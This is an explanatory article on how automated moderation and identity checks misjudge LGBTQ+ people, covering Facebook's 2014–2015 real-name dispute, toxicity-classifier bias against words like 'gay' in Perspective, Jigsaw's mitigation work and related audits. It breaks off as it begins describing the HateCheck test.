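# Content moderation and identity verification errors affecting LGBTQ+ people on social media

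## How platforms judge posts and people, and the errors they can make

Content moderation is how a social media company decides which posts may stay on its service and how widely they spread. Identity verification is how it checks that an account holder is a real, particular person, using a name, document or face. Companies do much of both with software because users publish far more than any staff could read. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that hundreds of billions of items were produced on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, in three months.

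Since at least 2014, LGBTQ+ people have complained that these systems fail them in particular. Platforms take down their lawful posts and accounts, leave up hate against queer and non-binary people, and treat real people as fake because a name, face or document does not fit a record that allows only male or female. The companies admit to mistakes, but they and their critics disagree about how many there are, whether the mistakes affect LGBTQ+ people more, and what it would cost to prevent them.

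LGBTQ+ stands for lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer, and the plus sign covers related identities. A transgender, or trans, person has a gender that differs from the sex recorded at their birth. A non-binary person's gender is neither exclusively man nor exclusively woman. Some non-binary people also call themselves trans and others do not, according to the *Glossary of Terms* from GLAAD, a US advocacy group. "Queer" was once only an insult. Many people who are not straight now use it for themselves, though not everyone likes it. It is the best-known reclaimed slur, meaning an insult that members of the targeted group use for themselves without contempt. Implicit hate is speech that is hostile to a group without using slurs or threats, and often without naming the group.

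### One post

A woman might post on Instagram, "Ten years out as a dyke, and my mum baked the cake." "Dyke" is a slur for lesbians that some lesbians have reclaimed.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy forbids slurs and attacks on people for their race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and several other characteristics. It allows slurs that speakers use about themselves or in an empowering way if the intention is clear. If the intention is unclear, Meta "may remove content". The policy therefore allows the cake post if the person or software judging it can tell what she meant.

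A classifier is software that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes this prediction and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. The decision depends on a threshold, the score above which the system acts. For example, a platform might delete posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process for moderation APIs, which are classifiers that companies offer as online services and whose inner workings outsiders cannot see. It also lists milder penalties, such as age barriers, blocking in certain countries and leaving a post out of recommendations. People are much more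 likely to notice that their post was deleted than that its reach was reduced, and they may also suspect reduced reach when it hasn't happened.

Meta ranks posts for human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. This suggests that a doubtful post with two hundred readers will wait behind many others. When a reviewer opens it, the company may supply background on the vocabulary. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a word that is hate speech when one person uses it and self-empowerment when another does.

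If the decision goes against her, the author can appeal, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company will restore posts it removed by mistake. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" with more advanced models. People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

### One account

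In a hypothetical case, a trans man named Sam joined Facebook ten years ago under the name his parents gave him. He has lived as Sam for a year and last month changed his profile to match. His driving licence still has the old name.

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy allows each person one Facebook account, in the name they go by in daily life. Someone who now goes by Sam must therefore use that name instead of their old one. But the same policy lists "repeated or significant changes to identity details, such as name or age" among the factors Meta weighs when it looks for deceptive accounts, so the change it requires of Sam could also count as a warning sign. Meta says it will ask for more information before it restricts or disables an account over a name.

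That request leads to a document check. Meta accepts one government document that shows a name together with a birth date or photo. Sam's licence is genuine, but it doesn't show the name he uses. Meta acknowledges that a person's authentic name may not appear on official papers, and also accepts two items from other bodies, such as a library card and proof of employment, if at least one shows a birth date or photo. Sam can pass this way if his library and employer have his current name on record. Not every document check depends on the name. Google's *Verifying your identity with a valid ID* asks that the date of birth on the document match the one on the account, and a change of name doesn't affect that.

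Meta may also use a face match, mostly when it suspects a break-in or wants to confirm who owns an account. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, software converts a video selfie, or in some cases the photo on an identity document, into numbers that represent the face. It does the same with the user's profile photos, including old ones, and compares the results. A match takes about a minute. If there is no match, a person may review the case, or Meta may ask for other proof. Sam's older photos could show his face from before he took testosterone. Meta's explanation gives no failure rate for trans users or for anyone else.

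An identity check need not involve gender. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal services, and they do not bind social networks. The guidelines divide the check into establishing that the claimed identity belongs to a single real person, checking that the evidence is sound, and confirming that the applicant is that person. The core information they recommend is name, birth date, address and a government ID number, and does not include sex. They also provide for a "trusted referee", a trained person who decides cases where the papers do not match the claim, such as after a recent change of name.

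### Two error rates and one threshold

A false positive, or wrongful flag, is a permitted post or a real account that a system marks as breaking the rules or fake. Deleting the cake post would be one, and so would disabling Sam's account. A false negative, or missed hate, is a post that breaks the rules on hate and that the system lets through. (Identity checks have their own version, the impostor who gets in.) Each error has a rate:

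- False-positive rate = permitted posts flagged ÷ all permitted posts
- False-negative rate = violating posts missed ÷ all violating posts

Lowering the threshold for flagging posts reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Suppose a classifier scores 110 posts, ten of them hateful. The hateful ones score between 0.55 and 0.98, four of them above 0.9. The permitted ones score under 0.3, except for five that contain reclaimed slurs and score between 0.6 and 0.85. With the threshold at 0.9, the system flags no permitted posts but misses six of the ten hateful ones. At 0.5, it catches all ten but also flags the five permitted posts with reclaimed slurs. The false-negative rate falls from 60% to zero, while the false-positive rate rises from zero to 5%. To reduce both, the company needs a classifier that gives those five posts lower scores.

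Zuckerberg (2025), Meta's chief executive, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything, and would look only for illegal and severe violations unless a user reported a post. "We're going to catch less bad stuff", he said, but Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that removals for hateful content on Facebook then fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018. That figure doesn't separate fewer mistakes from more missed hate, and Meta had also loosened its rules, so some posts no longer counted as violations.

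A classifier can rank posts fairly well and still make many errors if the threshold for flagging them is badly set. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective API, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, on 7,800 mostly subtle sentences, half of them hateful. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, even though it scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one about 83% of the time. The researchers saw similar gaps across the services they tested and suspect the threshold settings are the cause.

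### The same system, two groups

Error rates can differ between groups of users, and small differences matter more than they appear to. In an invented example, groups A and B each write 100,000 posts, and 1% of each group's posts break the rules. The system catches 90% of these violations in each group, but it wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts from group A and 4% from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
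|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Permitted posts | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 990 | 3,960 |
| All flagged posts | 1,890 | 4,860 |
| Share of flagged posts that really broke the rules | 48% | 19% |

The two groups break the rules at the same rate, and the system catches their violations equally well. Still, about four in five flags on group B's posts are wrong. Because violations are rare, the small percentage of the 99,000 permitted posts that the system wrongly flags far outnumbers the 900 violations it correctly catches. The system also flags group B more than twice as often, so someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that group B breaks the rules more.

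The bottom row of the table shows precision, and Meta publishes real figures for it. Meta's *Precision* page defines it as the share of content the company acted on that broke the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The error rate looks very different depending on whether mistakes are compared with all content or only with removals. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of everything users produced, but about one in ten removals.

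Neither measure shows how a particular group fares. If a platform made 1,000 removals and 90 were mistaken, its precision would be 91%. If 50 of those removals affected trans users and 30 of the 50 were mistaken, precision for trans users would be 40%, but overall precision would still be 91%.

### Words and meaning

A classifier can be too harsh on LGBTQ+ people's own speech and too lenient on hate against them if its score depends more on which words a post contains than on what the post means. Overall strictness alone would not explain both errors.

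Hartmann and colleagues found this pattern in all five moderation APIs they audited, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, using more than five million queries. In one test, they changed only the group named in a sentence, and LGBTQ+ identity terms such as "gay" raised the hate score in every service. They then traced which words had raised or lowered the scores of misjudged sentences. "Gay" recurred in harmless sentences that the services flagged, and words like "lucky", "health" and "brave" had lowered the scores of hateful sentences that the services missed.

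The likely reason is the training data. In HateXplain, a collection of human-written posts that the team used for testing, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled as hate. The companies don't disclose what they train on, but if their data is similar, a classifier can do quite well by treating the word "gay" as evidence of hate. It would then be likely to flag the cake post, and it may miss this one: "Our town used to get rats in the summer. Now it gets a parade." Meta's policy bans comparing people to vermin, but this post does so without using any word that would trigger a filter.

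Meta says its newer models better understand context, slang and coded language, where improvement would help most. The early results Meta published with the March 2026 announcement cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they don't show how well the models handle reclaimed slurs or implicit hate.

### Where the numbers come from

The error rates above all need someone to decide which posts really broke the rules, and researchers have gone about that in different ways.

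Tests on sentences give the clearest numbers because the researcher knows the label of every input and can compute both error rates. A template test can also show that a single word changed the result. But the labels are debatable. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the "hateful" sentences that the APIs had missed, they judged roughly a tenth of them not hateful. Their audit also covered only English and only the versions of the services running in 2024. A platform may use a different classifier, a different threshold or a human reviewer, so testing one component with sentences does not measure the whole deployed system.

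Test collections are also usually half hate speech, which inflates precision. In the two-group example, with 1,000 violating and 1,000 permitted posts per group, precision is 99% for A and 96% for B. If 1% of posts are violations, which is more realistic, the same classifier's precision is 48% for A and 19% for B.

Surveys and interviews can reveal effects that sentence tests can't, such as penalties that leave no public trace and people's decisions to stop posting certain things. Griffin (2024), in *The Heteronormative Male Gaze*, interviewed 12 queer Instagram users in Berlin and found that moderation also affected people whose own posts Instagram hadn't taken down, because it changed what their friends and communities shared. The participants were volunteers recruited through acquaintances, so the study can't provide an error rate. Larger surveys have related weaknesses, because people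 with a grievance may be more likely to respond and users often have to guess why a post disappeared or reached few people.

Griffin also distinguishes uneven enforcement of a rule from a rule that burdens one group even when the platform applies it perfectly, two complaints that users tend to confuse. Only uneven enforcement can produce a wrongful flag. If a platform perfectly applies a rule against something that queer people post more than others do, every removal counts as correct and the false-positive rate is zero.

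Records of real enforcement, such as company statistics, appeal outcomes and case files, are the only direct evidence of what a platform did to actual posts and accounts. They can reveal problems that no outside test would catch. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. But Meta's own staff check its accuracy by labeling a sample of removals against its rules, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. If they misread a reclaimed slur as the software did, the mistake is counted as a correct removal. Meta also publishes its precision only for Facebook and Instagram as a whole, not for any group of users. One reasonable defense is that calculating precision for LGBTQ+ people would require Meta to record who is gay or trans, and many of them would not want it to keep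 such a list.

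## 2014–2015: Facebook's real-name rule and accounts reported as fake

Sam, the hypothetical trans man whose driving licence still shows his old name, would have had more trouble under Facebook's 2014 rule than under Meta's current policy. Facebook asked for "your real name as it would be listed on your credit card", driver's licence or student ID, according to the burlesque performer Dottie Lux, who wrote about the dispute for a burlesque magazine.

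Facebook's sign-up software rejected some names, but the company didn't ask for proof of identity until later, usually after another user reported a name as fake. The Nameless Coalition (2015), an alliance of rights groups that included the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, described the process in an open letter to the company. Users could file any number of reports, as quickly as they liked, without evidence. Facebook then gave the account holder ten days to send identification, which they might not have. People who missed the deadline lost their account, could not download its contents, and had no right of appeal.

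People, rather than classifiers, reported and reviewed most of the accounts. Facebook said in September 2014 that it typically reviewed a profile only after a user had reported it, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, noted at the time. A company spokesperson later told the news site Colorlines that employees examined each ID by hand. The best-known wave of suspensions also began with a person filing reports. There were exceptions, and Global Voices' *Stopped and Frisked by Facebook* (2015) describes one user, Sands Fish, whom an automated check seems to have flagged.

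### September 2014

Salon (2014) reported on 12 September that Facebook had logged out the drag performer Sister Roma and made her replace the stage name she had used for 27 years with her "legal name", like the one on a driver's licence or credit card. She belongs to the Sisters of Perpetual Indulgence, a San Francisco order of drag nuns who do charity work. Facebook suspended hundreds of other performers and LGBTQ+ users in the same weeks.

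Hatmaker (2014), in *RealNamePolice and the real story behind Facebook's name policy fumble*, interviewed an anonymous user, known as RealNamePolice, who claimed to have started the reporting on 8 September. The user said they would pick one performer, go down the friend list and report every name that looked invented. They called a profile photo of someone in drag "a huge indicator". They said the accounts they reported disappeared the next day, except at weekends, when apparently nobody was processing reports. They put their total at hundreds to thousands in a week. Nobody has confirmed any of this, and Facebook never named the person it held responsible.

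The motive is also disputed. PinkNews' *‘Real Name Police’ targets ‘pervert’ drag performers on Facebook* (2014) reported that RealNamePolice had called on Twitter for help in ridding Facebook of "perverts, sickos and bullies". But the same person told Hatmaker that drag names were simply the easiest to spot, and Facebook denied that the person it blamed had been targeting LGBT people. The motive may not have mattered much, because someone who starts with one drag queen and works through friend lists will mostly reach other queer people.

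Facebook met a group of performers and their supporters at its headquarters later that month. Lux recalls that Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, defended the rule as protection against paedophiles and online bullying. Lux told the meeting that Facebook had flagged her surname and forced her to change it, although "Lux", unlike "Dottie", appeared on her ID.

That day Facebook offered to reactivate several hundred profiles for two weeks, during which their owners were to confirm their real names, switch to them, or turn their profiles into Pages, which are public accounts meant for businesses and performers. Lux objected that a Page didn't let performers interact with friends and fans as a profile did, and that they had to pay for reach.

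### The apology

On 1 October Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, apologised to drag performers, transgender people and the wider LGBT community. He wrote that one person had reported several hundred accounts as fake. He said staff missed the pattern because Facebook handled several hundred thousand fake-name reports every week, 99 percent of which concerned "bad actors doing bad things".

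Even if Cox's 99 percent figure was right, many reports were against people who had done nothing wrong. If "several hundred thousand" reports a week meant 300,000, the remaining 1 percent came to 3,000 a week, or more than 150,000 a year. Cox didn't explain how Facebook arrived at the figure. If staff counted an account as a bad actor whenever its owner failed to produce documents, the 99 percent included some people like Sister Roma.

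Cox then distinguished between legal and authentic names, which Facebook's messages had conflated. He wrote that the company had never required everyone to use a legal name, but wanted "the authentic name they use in real life", and "For Sister Roma, that's Sister Roma." If an authentic name is the one people know you by, her account had followed the rule all along, and flagging it was a false positive by Facebook's own standard. The word "never" is harder to accept, since Facebook had told her in writing three weeks earlier to use her legal name.

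More than 36,000 people had signed a petition supporting the performers, according to *Victory for drag queens in their fight against Facebook* (Huddleston, 2014). David Campos, a San Francisco city supervisor who had backed them, said the drag queens had spoken and Facebook had listened.

### Suspensions after the apology

By early 2015, Facebook was telling suspended users that they didn't seem to be using their "authentic name". EFF pointed out that the company had earlier said "real name". Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer, got the "authentic name" message although she was using her own name. She sent documents right away, but Facebook kept her out of her account for nearly a week, until news sites covered the story. A user calling himself Pale Horse boasted on a white separatist Facebook page that he had targeted her.

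Colorlines collected other Native American cases. Chase Iron Eyes, a tribal lawyer, twice sent Facebook his Standing Rock Sioux Tribe ID card, which he could use to vote in North Dakota, but his account stayed disabled. Facebook rejected Lance Browneyes's surname but accepted "Brown", so he spent two days on the site as Lance Brown, until he threatened to sue. Dezbah Bahee had to join under a nickname because the sign-up software rejected her Navajo first name, which is on her birth certificate, with a message that nicknames weren't allowed.

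More than a dozen Native users told Colorlines that they had changed their names on Facebook. Some had replaced their real names with ordinary-looking false ones like "James Johnson", and none of those users had run into any trouble since.

Trans users also kept losing accounts. On 26 June 2015, the day the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, Facebook locked out a trans woman known as Zip. She had worked at the company, where she started the feature that lets users enter a custom gender and wore the name Facebook later rejected on her staff badge. In an essay republished by Gizmodo Australia, she wrote that the lockout came shortly after she criticised Facebook's handling of the issue under an employee's post. She believed this was another case of a hostile user reporting a trans woman who had complained. The timing is consistent with this, but she couldn't see who had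 reported her.

The performers' campaign, #MyNameIs, met Facebook again in March. Sister Roma wrote to HuffPost that the company was treating the group as a test market for its customer service department. On 1 June the campaigners took buses to Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park. Sayed (2015), in *Facebook still messing with drag queens*, counted about 100 people, including Native Americans and survivors of domestic violence. The organisers said thousands of blocked users had written to them since October. That number suggests the problem went well beyond San Francisco, but it can't show what share of name checks went wrong because those users chose to write. Campos, who had praised Facebook in October, told the crowd that "nothing has happened".

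The protesters wanted Facebook to remove the option to report names as fake, stop asking for ID and create an appeals process. According to Digital Trends' *Protesters demonstrate outside Facebook HQ against ‘fake name’ policy*, the company responded that people would keep access to their accounts while they proved their names, and that the proof could be as informal as a magazine address label.

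### Why Facebook kept the rule

Facebook defended the rule mainly as a safety measure. The company argued that people behave better when others know who they are, and that a rule about names gives it grounds to remove impersonators and harassers. Davidson (2015), in *Facebook’s Zuckerberg defends controversial ‘real name’ policy*, reports Mark Zuckerberg's example of a woman who has left a violent husband. If he can use only his own name, she has to block him only once. This is a real benefit that a rule against abusive posts doesn't provide, because a new fake profile may not have done anything abusive yet.

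Cox's second reason was that real names had set Facebook apart from the rest of the internet. Zip agreed, and thought they had made the site more popular than any rival, because people talk more with friends they can recognise, and more activity means more advertising. She rejected the common theory that Facebook wanted legal names to sell to advertisers.

The only number for the safety argument comes from Schultz (2015), a Facebook executive who replied to the Nameless Coalition on 30 October. Schultz wrote that a review of reports had found people using names other than their own eight times more likely than the rest of Facebook's users to bully, harass or otherwise abuse others. But the review covered profiles that users had reported and whose owners Facebook had then asked to verify their names. A member of the coalition objected in Global Voices' *Facebook Vows to Improve Real Name Policy*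 (2015) that badly behaved users attract more reports of every kind, and that a correlation doesn't show that a false name causes abuse.

The first objection could account for the whole figure. Suppose 1% of all users are abusive, and the same is true of the 10,000 who use a pseudonym. That makes 100 abusers and 9,900 harmless people. If other users report the names of half the abusers but only 6% of the harmless people, Facebook will review 50 abusers and 594 others. Nearly 8% of the reviewed accounts will be abusive, about eight times the rate on the site, even though pseudonymous users are no more abusive than anyone else. These numbers are invented, and false names may well increase abuse, but Schultz's figure can't show whether they do.

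The San Francisco Bay Guardian (2014) made a more basic objection. Facebook didn't check names at sign-up and acted only on reports, and users could already report abuse. The newspaper argued that the name rule therefore only added a way to anonymously attack people who hadn't abused anyone. This goes a little too far, given Zuckerberg's example, but the rule helps in that example only if somebody notices the ex-husband's new profile and reports it. He could also report his former wife's pseudonym, and she would then have to send in identity documents or lose her account. The Nameless Coalition wrote that Facebook had in some cases restored accounts under the legal names on the documents, which exposed people to abusive former partners.

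### One person, one name

Facebook promised to accept the name a user's friends use, but by demanding documents it treated a name as something an institution decides. Even after the apology, Facebook's help page on names combined the two standards, asking for the name friends used, "as our acceptable identification forms would show".

A trans person early in transition, a drag performer or someone in hiding can be expected to use a name that differs from their legal one. For most people the two names match, so the check seems to test honesty, and a mismatch looks to a reviewer like a sign of deception. The coalition's groups had explained this to Facebook more than once. An earlier open letter, published by the ACLU of Northern California, says that transgender people often can't change their names legally, and that making them display the old one can expose them to harassment and violence.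 Global Voices argued that library cards and bank statements don't solve the problem, because people usually need government ID to get them, so these documents carry the same legal name.

Zip traced the problem to the assumption that each person has one name, which everyone uses at all times. In her view, people have several names because they belong to several social groups, and Facebook had to overrule some of those names to keep its model simple. She added that Facebook changes the names it claims to record. She had chosen her own name six years earlier, at the start of her transition, and people she met afterwards knew her by it partly because they saw it on Facebook. If Facebook forces someone back to an old name, she argued, friends will begin to use that one.

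She had never seen a trans person return to the site under their old name, whatever they lost by leaving. If that is typical, Facebook would have had trouble recognizing its mistakes, because an impostor who gives up and a trans woman who refuses to use her old name both leave behind an account whose owner never sent proof of identity.

### The changes of late 2015

The Nameless Coalition wanted Facebook to drop the rule altogether. Until then, it made five requests, which Schultz answered one by one.

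| The coalition's request | Facebook's answer |
|---|---|
| Allow pseudonyms where an everyday name puts someone in danger | No general exception. Users could explain their circumstances, and activists could run a Page without showing who was behind it |
| Make people who report a name support the claim with evidence | Reporters would have to say why they were reporting |
| Let people prove a name without government ID | Facebook already accepted items such as a utility bill, library card or magazine label |
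| Explain how Facebook stores documents, and let users encrypt them | Facebook would encrypt stored documents, cut off staff access after 30 days and delete the files soon afterwards |
| Create a proper appeal, with a second review | More room to explain and more personal help, but no promise of a second review |

Osofsky and Gage (2015), in *Community Support FYI*, announced the new tools that December. People who reported a name now had to complete several steps and give specifics. Account holders could tell reviewers that they had a "special circumstance" and describe it. Facebook had also begun to give people seven days' access to their accounts while they verified or updated their names. Facebook was testing the tools on a limited basis in the US before a worldwide release. The two executives wrote that the company was firmly committed to the rule and that "it is not changing".

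These changes dealt with real complaints. Reporters who had to give reasons couldn't go through a friend list as fast, and trans users could for the first time explain a mismatch instead of only failing the check. But a hostile reporter could still make up reasons. Earlier that year, EFF had proposed more direct measures, including capping the number of reports an account can file in a day, reviewing accounts that file many, and treating mass reporting as abuse in its own right. Any of these might have stopped the September 2014 campaign within hours. The December announcement included none of them. It also didn't give the number of people Facebook had wrongly asked for proof, so readers can't tell how much the new tools helped.

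Facebook added a Pride button in June 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that the company was still asking some users for identification, which could force trans people to reveal their birth names. Kate Kendell, who led the National Center for Lesbian Rights, thanked Facebook for its support and asked it to change the policy.

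## 2017–2021: Toxicity scores that rise when a post says "gay"

Early toxicity classifiers gave harmless sentences higher scores when the word "gay" was added, sometimes as high as those of insults. RealNamePolice, the user who claimed to have started the 2014 wave of reports on Facebook, had made a comparable mistake by treating a photo of someone in drag as a sign of a fake account.

The best-documented case is Perspective, a tool Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers and platforms deal with abusive comments. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and are usually quoted as percentages.

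Complaints began almost at once. Engadget reported in 2017 that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" was among the least toxic phrases. A Jigsaw spokesperson replied that the tool was a work in progress and that the company expected false positives. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, links to eight reports in its entry *High-Toxicity Assessed on Text Involving Women and Minority Groups*, including one in which the far-right site Infowars accused the tool of bias against conservatives. Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017) reported that the tool scored swearing as highly toxic and politely worded harmful statements as safe.

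### How a word acquires a score

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, traced the problem to the training data.

They trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. People rated each comment, marking it toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion. The classifier is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It produces a score for each comment, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to bring that score closer to the raters' label. After many rounds, comments that resemble the ones people marked toxic get high scores, even though no one tells the network which words are insults.

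Some words appeared in toxic comments far more often than in comments generally:

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

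These shares imply that about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. About 9.6% of all the comments, or roughly 12,300, were toxic, and 3% of those, about 370, contained "gay". About 640 comments, or 0.5% of the total, contained the word. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives 57.4% for the dataset that Dixon's team released.

If all you knew about one of these comments was that it contained "gay", "probably toxic" would be a good guess. The trouble comes with a sentence like "I am a gay man". The other words carry no evidence either way, so "gay" settles the score. The network could in principle have learned the difference, because the kind Dixon's team used can take context into account. But it had only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay" to learn from. For "transgender" it had around 25 comments in all, toxic and harmless together. (With so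 few, one or two comments can shift a ratio a lot, so the bottom rows of the table shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

The training data had too few ordinary sentences in which people mention being gay. Careless rating doesn't seem to have caused the false positives. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page of teaching material, Jigsaw was worried about bias and checked the raters' labels for accuracy early on. Users found false positives anyway, and a second audit showed that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender had toxic labels. People do use "gay" as an insult, and raters were right to mark such comments toxic. Jigsaw's conference slides show that a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82.

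### Adding harmless sentences

Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples of the affected words, using 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. They assumed that encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive, and a check of 1,000 passages found 99.5% of them harmless. For each affected word, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the level of the whole collection. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length.

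They compared three versions of the network: the original, one trained with the chosen passages, and a control trained with 4,620 random passages to check whether any extra text would have helped. They trained each version ten times because results vary from run to run. They then tested the versions on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by filling templates such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___" with 51 identity terms, including "gay", "trans" and "nonbinary".

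To sum up the results, they needed a single number for how unevenly a classifier treats different words. They used this:

False-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false-positive rate over all the test sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing the term *t*. The formula adds up the gaps between the two rates for every term, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative. Here is an invented case with four terms and 100 harmless sentences for each, where the percentages are the share that each classifier wrongly flags.

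| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| trans | 30% | 16% | 50% |
| Christian | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| French | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall rate | 25% | 14% | 50% |
| Sum of the gaps | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 |

For classifier 1, the gaps are 0.25, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.60. Classifier 2 is better in every sense. Classifier 3 scores zero even though it flags half of all harmless sentences, because it does so at the same rate for every term. The measure is therefore useful only alongside an ordinary measure of accuracy. It also depends on the threshold and grows with the number of terms, so results from different tests can't be compared directly.

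In the real experiment, the sum for false positives fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. In the control it was 77.72, so extra text alone didn't help. The sum for false negatives also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73. On ordinary comments, the chance that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one barely changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

The figures presumably cover all ten training runs, because 51 gaps of at most 1 can't add up to 74. If so, a typical word's false-positive rate was about 14.5 percentage points away from the overall rate before the change and about 10.4 points away afterwards. The change helped, but more than two-thirds of the unevenness remained.

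### What Jigsaw changed

Jigsaw told Fortune in September 2017 that Perspective was at an early stage and would improve. It also started a blog, "The False Positive", about the tool's difficulties. It then added the balancing method to Perspective.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares Perspective's first model with a later one, TOXICITY@6, that Jigsaw built this way. The first model too often scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual", "gay" or "lesbian" higher than toxic sentences that didn't mention those groups. The later model reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Toxic sentences about particular groups rarely scored too low, but this is only partly reassuring because the templates were simple sentences that anyone would recognise as toxic or harmless.

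Google also asked LGBTQ+ people for help. Its *Fairness matters* introduced Project Respect, an open collection of positive statements such as "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out". Jigsaw began publishing model cards, which describe how a model performs and what it is suited for. Jigsaw told Fortune (2019) that its techniques had reduced bias that might affect people who identify as gay, homosexual or black.

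Jigsaw deserves some credit for how the problem came to light, because Perspective had a public demo where anyone could type in a sentence and see its score. According to Jigsaw's slides, the demo helped the company find and fix problems. Facebook and Instagram users have no similar way to test the classifiers used to moderate their posts.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decisions, still found the bias in 2020 when it tested 198 phrases in English, French and German for *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, but only 3% with "French man" instead. A mild comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 5% in French and 71% in German. A website with a threshold of 70% would have flagged the German version and published the other two.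 AlgorithmWatch attributed the differences between languages to different training data, which is plausible, though Google didn't answer its questions.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

Adding harmless sentences containing "gay" to the training data does little to help people who call their friends "bitches". In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied this kind of speech by using Perspective to score tweets by prominent US drag queens and comparing the results with scores for other accounts, including those of white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts.

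Dias Oliva and colleagues explain this with mock impoliteness, a term from linguistics for insults that friends exchange without meaning them. Earlier research had found that LGBTQ+ people use it to cope with hostility. Years of trading insults with friends leave a person better prepared for a stranger who means them. When they read the tweets, Dias Oliva and colleagues found words that would usually be offensive but carried a different meaning among LGBTQ+ speakers. Perspective scored these words as if they were ordinary abuse.

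How much of this counts as an error depends on what Perspective was for. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that would probably make people leave a discussion, whether or not its author was a racist. White nationalists who want an audience can write calmly, and a calm tweet may not drive many people away. On this view, Perspective worked as intended and was the wrong tool for spotting extremists. This defence is weaker for drag queens' tweets, because the score reflects how raters reacted to similar words in other people's conversations. A drag queen's followers are unlikely to leave because she called one of them a bitch, and some probably follow her partly for that kind of insult.

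The comparison also can't separate the effects of queer speech and swearing on the scores. White nationalists and drag queens differ in many ways, so straight comedians who swear as often as drag queens would be a better comparison group. If their tweets scored just as high, the problem would be that Perspective rates rude humour in general as toxic, which might still hurt drag queens more than most people.

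The study measured scores, not removals, so it doesn't show which tweets Twitter removed or hid, or what software it used to decide. Even on a site that uses Perspective, the harm depends on how the site uses the score. Dixon and colleagues had pointed out that a bias against "gay" would silence people if a website deleted every high-scoring comment. If moderators instead checked every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than the rest. The New York Times, which used Perspective, ran an experiment much like AlgorithmWatch's and told its human moderators about the results.

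The study does establish a risk, because a platform that automatically removed tweets based on these scores would have penalized a number of drag queens more than white nationalists.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test that shows which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong. They first read earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, some of which represent LGBT+ people. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate, when people quote an abusive remark to call it out.

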